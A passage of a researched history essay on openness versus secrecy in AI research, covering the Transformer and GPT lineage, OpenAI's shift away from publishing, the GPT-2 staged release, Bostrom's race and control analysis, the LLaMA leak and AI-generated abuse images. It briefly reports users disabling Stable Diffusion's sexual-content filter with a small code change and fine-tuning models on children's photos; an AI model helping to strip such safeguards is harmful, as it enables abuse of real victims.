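A stack of such layers is hard to train, and here the inventors borrowed again:

- **Residual connections** add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer has to learn only a correction and information can pass through many layers intact. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published them in December 2015, after winning that year's ImageNet contest with them.
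- **Layer normalization** rescales the numbers inside a layer so that they average zero and have a standard spread, which keeps training stable. Jimmy Ba and Ryan Kiros of Toronto published it in 2016 with Hinton, who by then also worked at Google.
- **The Adam optimizer** decides how far to move each weight at each training step, based on running averages of that weight's recent adjustments. Diederik Kingma of Amsterdam and Ba published it in December 2014.

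Google's staff had helped with some of this, but attention, residual connections and Adam came from elsewhere, and residual connections came from Microsoft, a direct competitor. The inventors also tested their system on public data from an open annual contest, comparing it with others on English-German and English-French translation.

This history supports the claim that openness helped, since one company could combine ideas from several laboratories without rediscovering them. It doesn't show how long Google would have waited for those ideas without openness, though the wait might have been short for some of them. A Swiss group had published highway networks, a close relative of residual connections, seven months before Microsoft's paper. A month before the Transformer appeared, Facebook researchers published a translation system that also gave up word-by-word reading.

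### GPT and BERT

Google released the Transformer's code as well as the paper. A year later, in June 2018, OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in 2015, published its first GPT. Alec Radford and colleagues kept only the decoder half of the Transformer and trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 books that researchers at Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected. The training needed no hand-made labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on twelve language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it set records on nine of them.

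Google responded to GPT with BERT in October 2018, sixteen months after the Transformer paper. Jacob Devlin and colleagues built it from the encoder half of the Transformer, while GPT used the decoder half. They hid some of the words in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, whereas GPT could use only the words that came before. They made one version of BERT the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two. That version averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a public collection of language tests, against GPT's 75.1. The comparison was imperfect because BERT had also trained on Wikipedia.

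OpenAI and Google both released their code and weights. On 29 October, less than three weeks after the BERT paper, Delangue's company Hugging Face opened the public repository that became its Transformers library. The library began as a conversion of BERT to PyTorch.

OpenAI built GPT by taking Google's Transformer in a direction Google had not yet published, and Google could then compare its own work with GPT and improve on it. Google might have developed BERT without GPT, since it had the Transformer and plenty of text, and other groups were also training models on unlabelled text. Still, exchanges like this are one way a company can gain from publishing its methods.

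### Did shared tests narrow the field?

The sociologists Koch and Peterson think the shared tests behind this speed also had a drawback. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods competed, and researchers valued them for different reasons, such as needing few examples or producing decisions that people could follow. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for each family from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while work on the other families stayed level, so the others' share of the fast-growing field shrank.

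Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the tests. If researchers need a record score to get published, the safest approach is to make a small change to the current best method. For large companies, adding data and computers was even safer. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from this might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed" some, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Researchers' understanding of why their methods worked fell behind. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, ended a 2020 paper on improvements to it by attributing their success to "divine benevolence".

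If they are right, openly shared benchmarks may have helped steer the field toward systems that are unusually hard to explain, which would count against the claim that openness made AI safer.

Much of the best reply comes from their own history. Researchers had used shared benchmarks for 25 years while several methods flourished, so the benchmarks cannot have caused the narrowing alone. Around 2012, graphics chips and large data sets became available, and neural networks could make better use of them than rival methods could. Benchmarks also helped an unpopular idea gain acceptance. At about the time of AlexNet, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought could offer no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet's lead of nearly eleven percentage points on a test with hidden answers was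 much harder to dismiss.

LeCun made a related argument in 2017, after two prize-winning researchers compared deep learning to alchemy. He replied that preferring a worse method because it comes with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

This explains why neural networks won, but it doesn't show whether the field was right to drop almost everything else afterwards. Other methods might have improved a great deal with even a small part of the money, but nobody tested this. Koch and Peterson themselves accept that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because of its narrow tests, and they think it is impossible to say whether a field that works this way builds knowledge better or worse than a more varied one.

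## 2015 to 2021: the first arguments for holding research back

OpenAI, the laboratory that built GPT, began with a promise to share its work. In its founding announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a return. It wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, who co-chaired it with Sam Altman, thought openness was a protection. He told the journalist Steven Levy that if everyone had AI powers, no one person or small group could have "AI superpower".

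The founders had never planned to share everything. Emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show that three weeks before the announcement, Altman wanted to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a warning that giving AI away could make the world less safe. The copy on the website Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", presumably Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind.

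The warning linked to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow very suddenly. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same day and agreed that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation from Sutskever just before the words about recruitment.

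Delangue describes the fear of sharing as a myth that arose after the open years. These emails show that some leaders of an open laboratory took that fear seriously in 2016, when they had no product to protect.

By the time OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less, it also had a financial motive to do so. In April 2018 it published a Charter, which Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI presented to a House subcommittee that month. OpenAI wrote there that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less. But according to OpenAI's later account, its leaders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and had decided by the end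 of that year to create a for-profit company.

### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the question in much more detail than the founders did in their emails. He treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and can share some of these while keeping others secret.

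Bostrom argues that, in the short run, publishing methods and code lets more people use them at almost no extra cost. He expects a real but small benefit, because so much was already public.

Over a longer period, openness can weaken the reward for private investment. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a better method, but a rule forces it to publish the result. Competitors who paid nothing can then offer the same thing at the same price, so the company may decide not to spend the money. Some rewards would survive such a rule. Copying takes time, and publishing would still help with hiring. An inventor may also own something that the invention makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a way to extract its own hard-to-reach ore. Bostrom leaves open whether a general rule would speed up progress or slow it down, because he can't tell whether these rewards and the reduction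 in duplicated work would make up for the lost investment. He thinks a single laboratory that chooses to share more than its profits would justify probably speeds up progress, especially if it shares theory rather than a product that competes with others.

Bostrom then considers AI that matches or surpasses people. Its makers would have to ensure that it does what they intend, and society would have to ensure that whoever controls it serves the common good. If openness brings such AI sooner, there is less time to prepare. He considers this effect fairly weak because he expects a little more openness to change the pace only modestly.

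He worries more that openness would make the race closer. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, and more of them stay near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can stop for six months and still be first if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, it will be overtaken, and the new leader might skip the control work. In a close race, a laboratory also risks falling behind if it uses safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

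In one of his notes, Bostrom uses a simple model to show how sharing affects who can compete. The model assumes that building an AI takes k key ideas and that each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a particular idea and p^k of finding them all. A group of n researchers finds each idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), so it is (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all.

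Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding a given idea. In a group of ten such researchers, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65 percent. If a project needs three ideas and everybody works in secret, the group has a 28 percent chance of finding them all and the lone researcher has a 0.1 percent chance. If others have already published two of the three, the chances rise to 65 and 10 percent. Openness therefore helps small teams compete if ideas are the scarcest resource. If compute is scarcer, openness favours whoever can afford the most chips. Bostrom didn't know whether ideas or compute would be scarcer.

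He accepts Musk's point that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, but he doubts that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all copy the same code, their AIs may all have the same flaw. He also notes that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

Openness about safety techniques avoids most of these problems, and Bostrom thinks it "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much other information. Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to performance. A developer soon finds out if a program can't do its task, but can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe, so a second opinion is more useful on safety.

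Bostrom also considers a laboratory that starts open and closes later, as Sutskever had proposed. Early openness might do little harm, since methods published long before advanced AI would have spread by then anyway. But if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody has reason to trust it to share the most important results, and that trust was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

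The argument about pausing assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. A company could instead spend the six months making its system more capable, in which case secrecy would not have made anyone safer. Bostrom also explains how openness could make a race closer without measuring the size of the effect.

Some people were already looking for a practical compromise. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because readers have trouble rebuilding a program from a paper. Krakovna saw this difficulty, which Sonnenburg and colleagues had complained about nine years earlier, as a safety margin.

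### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI acted on its Charter's warning on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT, with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a text, it could write another page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. Others contained odd errors, such as fires burning under water.

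OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI acknowledged that others could rebuild the model and that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

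The announcement did not mention releasing larger versions step by step. OpenAI adopted that plan in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

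The scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the unreleased models under agreements with OpenAI. In their first experiments, they gave GPT-2 the beginning of a New York Times story and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations with each model and kept the three or four most readable. At one stage they showed each version to 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, according to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). About 66 percent of readers found the 355-million-weight model's text credible, compared with about 75 percent for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the figure for real articles (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

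The scores in the table come from a follow-up in which nobody picked out the best texts, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The full model scored 0.19 points more than the version before it, and OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release it, but it scored 0.84 points more than the version released in May. Small increases like these can add up, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about marginal risk.

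Detection proved difficult. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI estimated that a useful system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts from people and 10,000 from GPT-2, and a detector classifies 95 percent of each correctly. It catches 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 50,000 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag only 1,000 human posts.

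Outsiders could work on detectors without the weights. In May OpenAI published large samples of text from all four versions, so researchers could study the full model's writing six months before they could run it. Access to that text mattered because, as Solaiman and colleagues found, detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's.

They also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, and a few announced plans. The researchers found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse, but skilled criminals and governments would have been much harder to spot than people posting on forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute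 of International Studies, showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda for each cause.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. They valued the cloud computing they used at about $50,000.

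So withholding the full model kept anything like it from the public for about six months. The last stage of the plan delayed very little, because others had released larger models since August, as OpenAI acknowledged in November. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Withholding the model before August may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little to prevent, and the forum searches cannot show which.

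### The quarrel over GPT-2

Many researchers objected to the February decision, including François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or repeat the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on the decision itself but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, pointed out that GPT-2 was a scaled-up GPT and one of a series of ever larger language models from several laboratories.

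Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and helps explain the reaction. For a researcher, code is like a laboratory notebook, and the trained model is the most exact description of the result, so refusing to share them looks like refusing to show the evidence. But the same files also let anyone run the system. Shevlane writes that AI systems have travelled the world with "diplomatic immunity", because people treated them first as scientific knowledge and not as something hazardous.

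Rowan Zellers and colleagues argued that publishing systems that generate fake news would help defenders. They built one, GROVER, and found that its largest version recognised text from GROVER models 92 percent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues replied that a published generator also helps attackers, and that no detector is foolproof. Outside OpenAI, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also supported withholding the model. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that before releasing a model, researchers had to consider how people might misuse it.

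Giving four partner institutions access partly answered the complaint that nobody could check OpenAI's claims. But OpenAI had chosen the partners, and a partner might worry about losing access if it published embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral board decide who gets to study a model early.

By November OpenAI had conceded to its critics that determined people could rebuild the full GPT-2 model whatever it did, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions. Withholding the full model could still slow down people with less skill or money, and OpenAI expected its staged release to affect mainly them.

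### When publication helps attackers

Both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published a case for release in a post titled *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The "zero-day" in the title is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it.

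Security researchers have an established way of handling such flaws. Someone who finds one in a web browser tells the browser's maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has released a fix. Other programmers then learn to avoid the same mistake. Attackers also learn about the flaw, but by then it is disappearing as users install the fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this reasoning works for AI. They compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have made the same discovery anyway, or if they lack the skills and equipment to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication gets more people working on a remedy, if a good remedy exists and if everyone who needs it can adopt it cheaply.

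Disclosing software flaws usually does well by these standards. An attacker may already know about the flaw, a single fix removes it, and an update can reach millions of computers within days. A program that writes convincing fake news is a harder case, because people believe plausible stories and a software update can't change that. Detectors offer some protection, but every website would need one, and an attacker can keep adjusting the generator until its text evades them.

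It is also unclear whom a researcher should warn. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and other groups, gives the example of fake video. Fake video exploits a weakness in human vision, so there is no company like Microsoft or Apple to notify. A researcher could warn people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and asking around might reveal that the technique exists.

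Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't assume that publication favours defence, and should learn from other fields as well as software. Publication looks riskier in biology, where protecting people against a disease takes far longer than updating software. In 2018 a journal described how to synthesise horsepox, although microbiologists feared that the information could help someone bring back smallpox.

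The framework doesn't settle what OpenAI should have done with GPT-2. Withholding the model achieved less because other groups could rebuild it within months. But there was also no reliable defence against the text it generated, which made release riskier. People can accept both points and still disagree about which matters more.

### Attempts at shared rules

A laboratory accomplishes little by holding back research that another is about to publish. Solaiman and colleagues write that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. Even after the announcement, it was largely unable to find out how far along the replications were.

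Conferences could reach far more researchers at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Authors had a strong reason to comply, because employers look for papers at such conferences when they hire. But raising a controversial subject might attract trouble, which gave them less reason to be frank. Researchers also rarely have training in risk assessment, and someone who develops a general method may have little idea what others will build with it. Describing a harm in detail could also give somebody the idea of causing it. The rule applied only once the research was finished. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

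The Partnership on AI, which had been working with OpenAI on the subject since 2019, published a white paper in 2021 with two recommendations for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should disclose more in their papers about possible consequences, and make discussing them a normal part of research.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms earlier in a project, and give credit to staff who identify them.
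- **Conferences and journals** should consider consequences in peer review, and create a separate process for judging risky papers.

The Partnership wrote that in most cases the responsible choice is probably to publish as openly as possible. For riskier work, it described options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory could announce a release date in advance, share a model only with researchers it trusts, or wait until another group is about to publish the same thing.

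These recommendations were not binding, and competition could easily undermine them, as the Partnership's own list of what could go wrong shows. A laboratory might delay a system to make it safer while a competitor launches a similar one. A talented young researcher might choose an employer that lets staff publish everything without review. A company might also protect its trade secrets and call it social responsibility. Outsiders would struggle to tell that apart from real caution, because the same decision can serve both purposes. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own service, which let it both block misuse and charge for access.

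## 2020 to 2024: leading labs stop disclosing and model weights spread

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but still published how it had built the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed the size and settings of eight versions, from 125 million weights to 175 billion. They named five sources of text and gave the share of training that came from each. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of a far larger collection of web pages. They also admitted that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

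A competitor can use figures like these to estimate how much computation a copy would need. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Outsiders could not do this calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld almost everything else about how it built the model, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such systems.

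| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights in 96 layers | withheld |
| Training data | five sources, with amounts and shares | "publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training settings | batch size, learning rate, 300 billion tokens | withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | withheld |
| Compute | about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | withheld |
| Weights | withheld | withheld |
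| Test results | published | published |

OpenAI did publish some research with GPT-4. It showed that much smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, had let it predict the finished model's error on a set of computer code. But its chart of the results gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the total. OpenAI also published a long account of the model's risks and released its testing software. It kept sharing safety findings after it stopped sharing methods, roughly as its 2018 Charter had said it would.

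The day after the announcement, James Vincent published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the two reasons, titled *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever said that many companies wanted to build the same thing, and that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. Of OpenAI's earlier openness he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." This is a little odd, because Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open later and that sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime.

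Some people suspected that OpenAI also feared copyright lawsuits over its training data. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in it. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that outsiders could not predict where the model would fail without knowing its training data. He compared it to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever accepted that letting more people study the models would improve understanding of them, and OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that purpose.

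In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025).

### Google holds back its papers

OpenAI built ChatGPT on the Transformer, an architecture Google had published. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to hold off sharing their work. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. The new policy gave Google the chance to use a paper's findings in products before researchers could publish it. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly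 to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing something like the Transformer paper today. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, and The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays their view that the company wanted to protect its lead.

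A six-month delay can matter a great deal. OpenAI published GPT a year after Google published the Transformer paper. If Google had imposed the same embargo on that paper, OpenAI might have published GPT six months later than it did, unless it had found something similar in the meantime.

Google seems to have had a different motive for withholding weights. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told the researcher Ben Cottier in 2022 that ethical concerns were the most important reason for not releasing its language models, and that managers were genuinely worried about the models falling into the wrong hands. A year later, the reported reasons for holding back papers were mostly commercial.

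### Most conference papers became more open

Meanwhile, the rest of the field was sharing more. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

They estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64 percent of the experimental papers from 2024, compared with 28 percent from 2014. They based this on success rates from an earlier study rather than rerunning experiments themselves. Researchers in that study reproduced 86 percent of papers with open code and data, and 33 percent of papers with open data alone. In 2024, 64 percent of papers had open code and data and 27 percent had open data alone, and 0.64 × 86 plus 0.27 × 33 comes to about 64. The estimate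 is rough because the earlier study tested only 22 such papers.

The share of papers with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. This doesn't prove that companies published fewer papers, because the five conferences nearly doubled their output, from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024.

The papers that companies did publish were as well documented as university papers. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on seven kinds of information, such as code, data and hardware, for each conference and year. Company papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons and university papers in 177, with one tie. Chance could easily produce that difference. Company papers did better from 2018 onwards.

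Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a commercial advantage. Their method misses papers that companies decided not to write and documents that companies published themselves, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The average paper can therefore become more open even as companies disclose less about the methods behind the best models.

Universities could not replace what the companies withheld. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic laboratories' share of notable models using unusually large amounts of compute for their time fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion weights, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. Academics increasingly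 studied models that companies had trained and released, so their work depended on further releases.

### How others caught up with GPT-3

In 2022 Cottier, working for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how the ability to build a model like GPT-3 had spread. He studied nine language models that matched GPT-3 in scale or were built in an attempt to match it. Their developers nearly always published the design and training settings, but five of the nine kept their training code private, and only one released all of its training data. Cottier thinks companies published the details partly to make their results credible and to attract researchers.

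A rich laboratory could catch up quickly. DeepMind dates its model Gopher to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Researchers outside the big companies waited much longer for a model they could examine. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, set out to copy GPT-3 and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of the size. In May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3.

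Cottier estimated how much time various kinds of sharing saved these groups, or would have saved them:

| What was shared | Did OpenAI share it? | Who benefits | Time saved | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | yes | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code | no | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | no | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | no | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
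| The knowledge that GPT-3 existed | yes | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

These are one researcher's guesses, based on documents and conversations with developers, and the ranges are wide. Still, by far the largest estimate is for simply knowing that a model of GPT-3's size worked so well. Cottier could not tell how much of those six months to attribute to the paper, to inside information and to public excitement. The excitement grew mainly after people posted examples from OpenAI's paid service, so launching the product might have alerted competitors even without a paper. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

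OpenAI's published settings also reduced the cost of replicating GPT-3. Developers normally have to try many settings on smaller models, and Cottier estimated that having OpenAI's list cut the compute needed by about 8 percent, or about $440,000. EleutherAI could not afford a full search and based its settings on OpenAI's.

According to Cottier, the biggest obstacle was getting enough compute, and the second biggest was finding people who could train such large models. Shared code helped with the second. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all used Megatron-LM, software Nvidia had published for training one model across many chips. The cloud company CoreWeave lent EleutherAI compute for free, partly to test its new machines.

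Cottier was 90 percent confident that code published a year or more late would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, since they had already written their own. Late releases most helped those who were furthest behind.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described the training in detail and reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. Meta had trained the smaller model on far more text. It published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use.

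About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the weights and passed them on through file-sharing networks, where no single website held the files.

Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that could run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Storing 7 billion weights as 16-bit numbers takes 14 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits makes the model slightly worse but cuts this to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

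A team at Stanford then made Alpaca, a cheap imitation of OpenAI's assistants. They paid less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them in three hours, for less than $100 of computing. In a small blind comparison, team members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost and the model's tendency to make things up, but anyone with the leaked weights could follow the published recipe.

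Alpaca was less impressive than its score suggests. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that the examples did not cover, they closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. Turning an existing model into a helpful assistant was cheap, but training the underlying model was expensive. Meta had already paid for that training, and the leak made the resulting model available for free.

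The leak exposed a weakness in giving weights to many approved people. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak with four recipients, the number of institutions that studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI, is about 0.4 percent. With a thousand recipients, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Careful vetting can lower each person's risk, but a developer that wants wide access must still trust many people. OpenAI avoided this risk with its GPT-3 customers because they could use the model without receiving its weights.

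In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta criticising how little it had done to prevent misuse. Meta nevertheless chose to be more open, and in July it released Llama 2, which almost anyone, including most businesses, could download. Meta had lost some control through the leak, but the leak had also brought thousands of programmers to its models, and academics had started to base their own research on them.

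### Abusive images

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights comes from image-generating models. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. Its training data came from LAION, a public collection of links to web images in which researchers later found suspected child abuse material. The download included a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code. They could also fine-tune the model on a handful of photographs of a person to produce new pictures of that person.

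In autumn 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. When the IWF returned to the forum in 2024, it found more than 3,500 new criminal images.

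The IWF found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect them. They exchanged advice on doing so, and some fine-tuned models on pictures of children whose abuse images had already circulated for years. Any stricter limits Stability AI put on later versions would not affect the copies people already had.

The figures come from a forum that the IWF chose because offenders gathered there, so they don't show how common such images were elsewhere. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) found that realistic AI images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material in the communities they studied, though they expected the share to grow. Even a small share can do damage, because investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist, and real victims see new images of themselves.

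### The policy argument

By the autumn of 2023, governments were asking whether to restrict the release of weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not release some future models, because highly capable models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They accepted that open source had done a lot of good for most software and AI.

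They then asked, for each main benefit of openness, whether a developer could achieve it another way. To get outside scrutiny, it could give researchers special access, hire independent auditors or pay people who find flaws. To spread the benefits and the power more widely, it could share profits or give the public a say in its decisions. If these alternatives provide most of the benefit and the model is dangerous enough, releasing the weights isn't worth the risk.

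A weakness of most of these alternatives is that they depend on the developer's goodwill, as the institutions that studied GPT-2 did. People who download the weights don't need the developer's permission. Seger and colleagues were also writing about models that did not yet exist, so they had to rely on forecasts of what those models could do.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the greater danger was a few companies controlling the systems through which people get their information. Andrew Ng accused some large companies of exaggerating the risks to get rid of competitors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted both in a survey of the debate, but warned against dividing it into two camps. It pointed out that people who care most about safety can still disagree, because open weights let more people both find flaws and exploit them.

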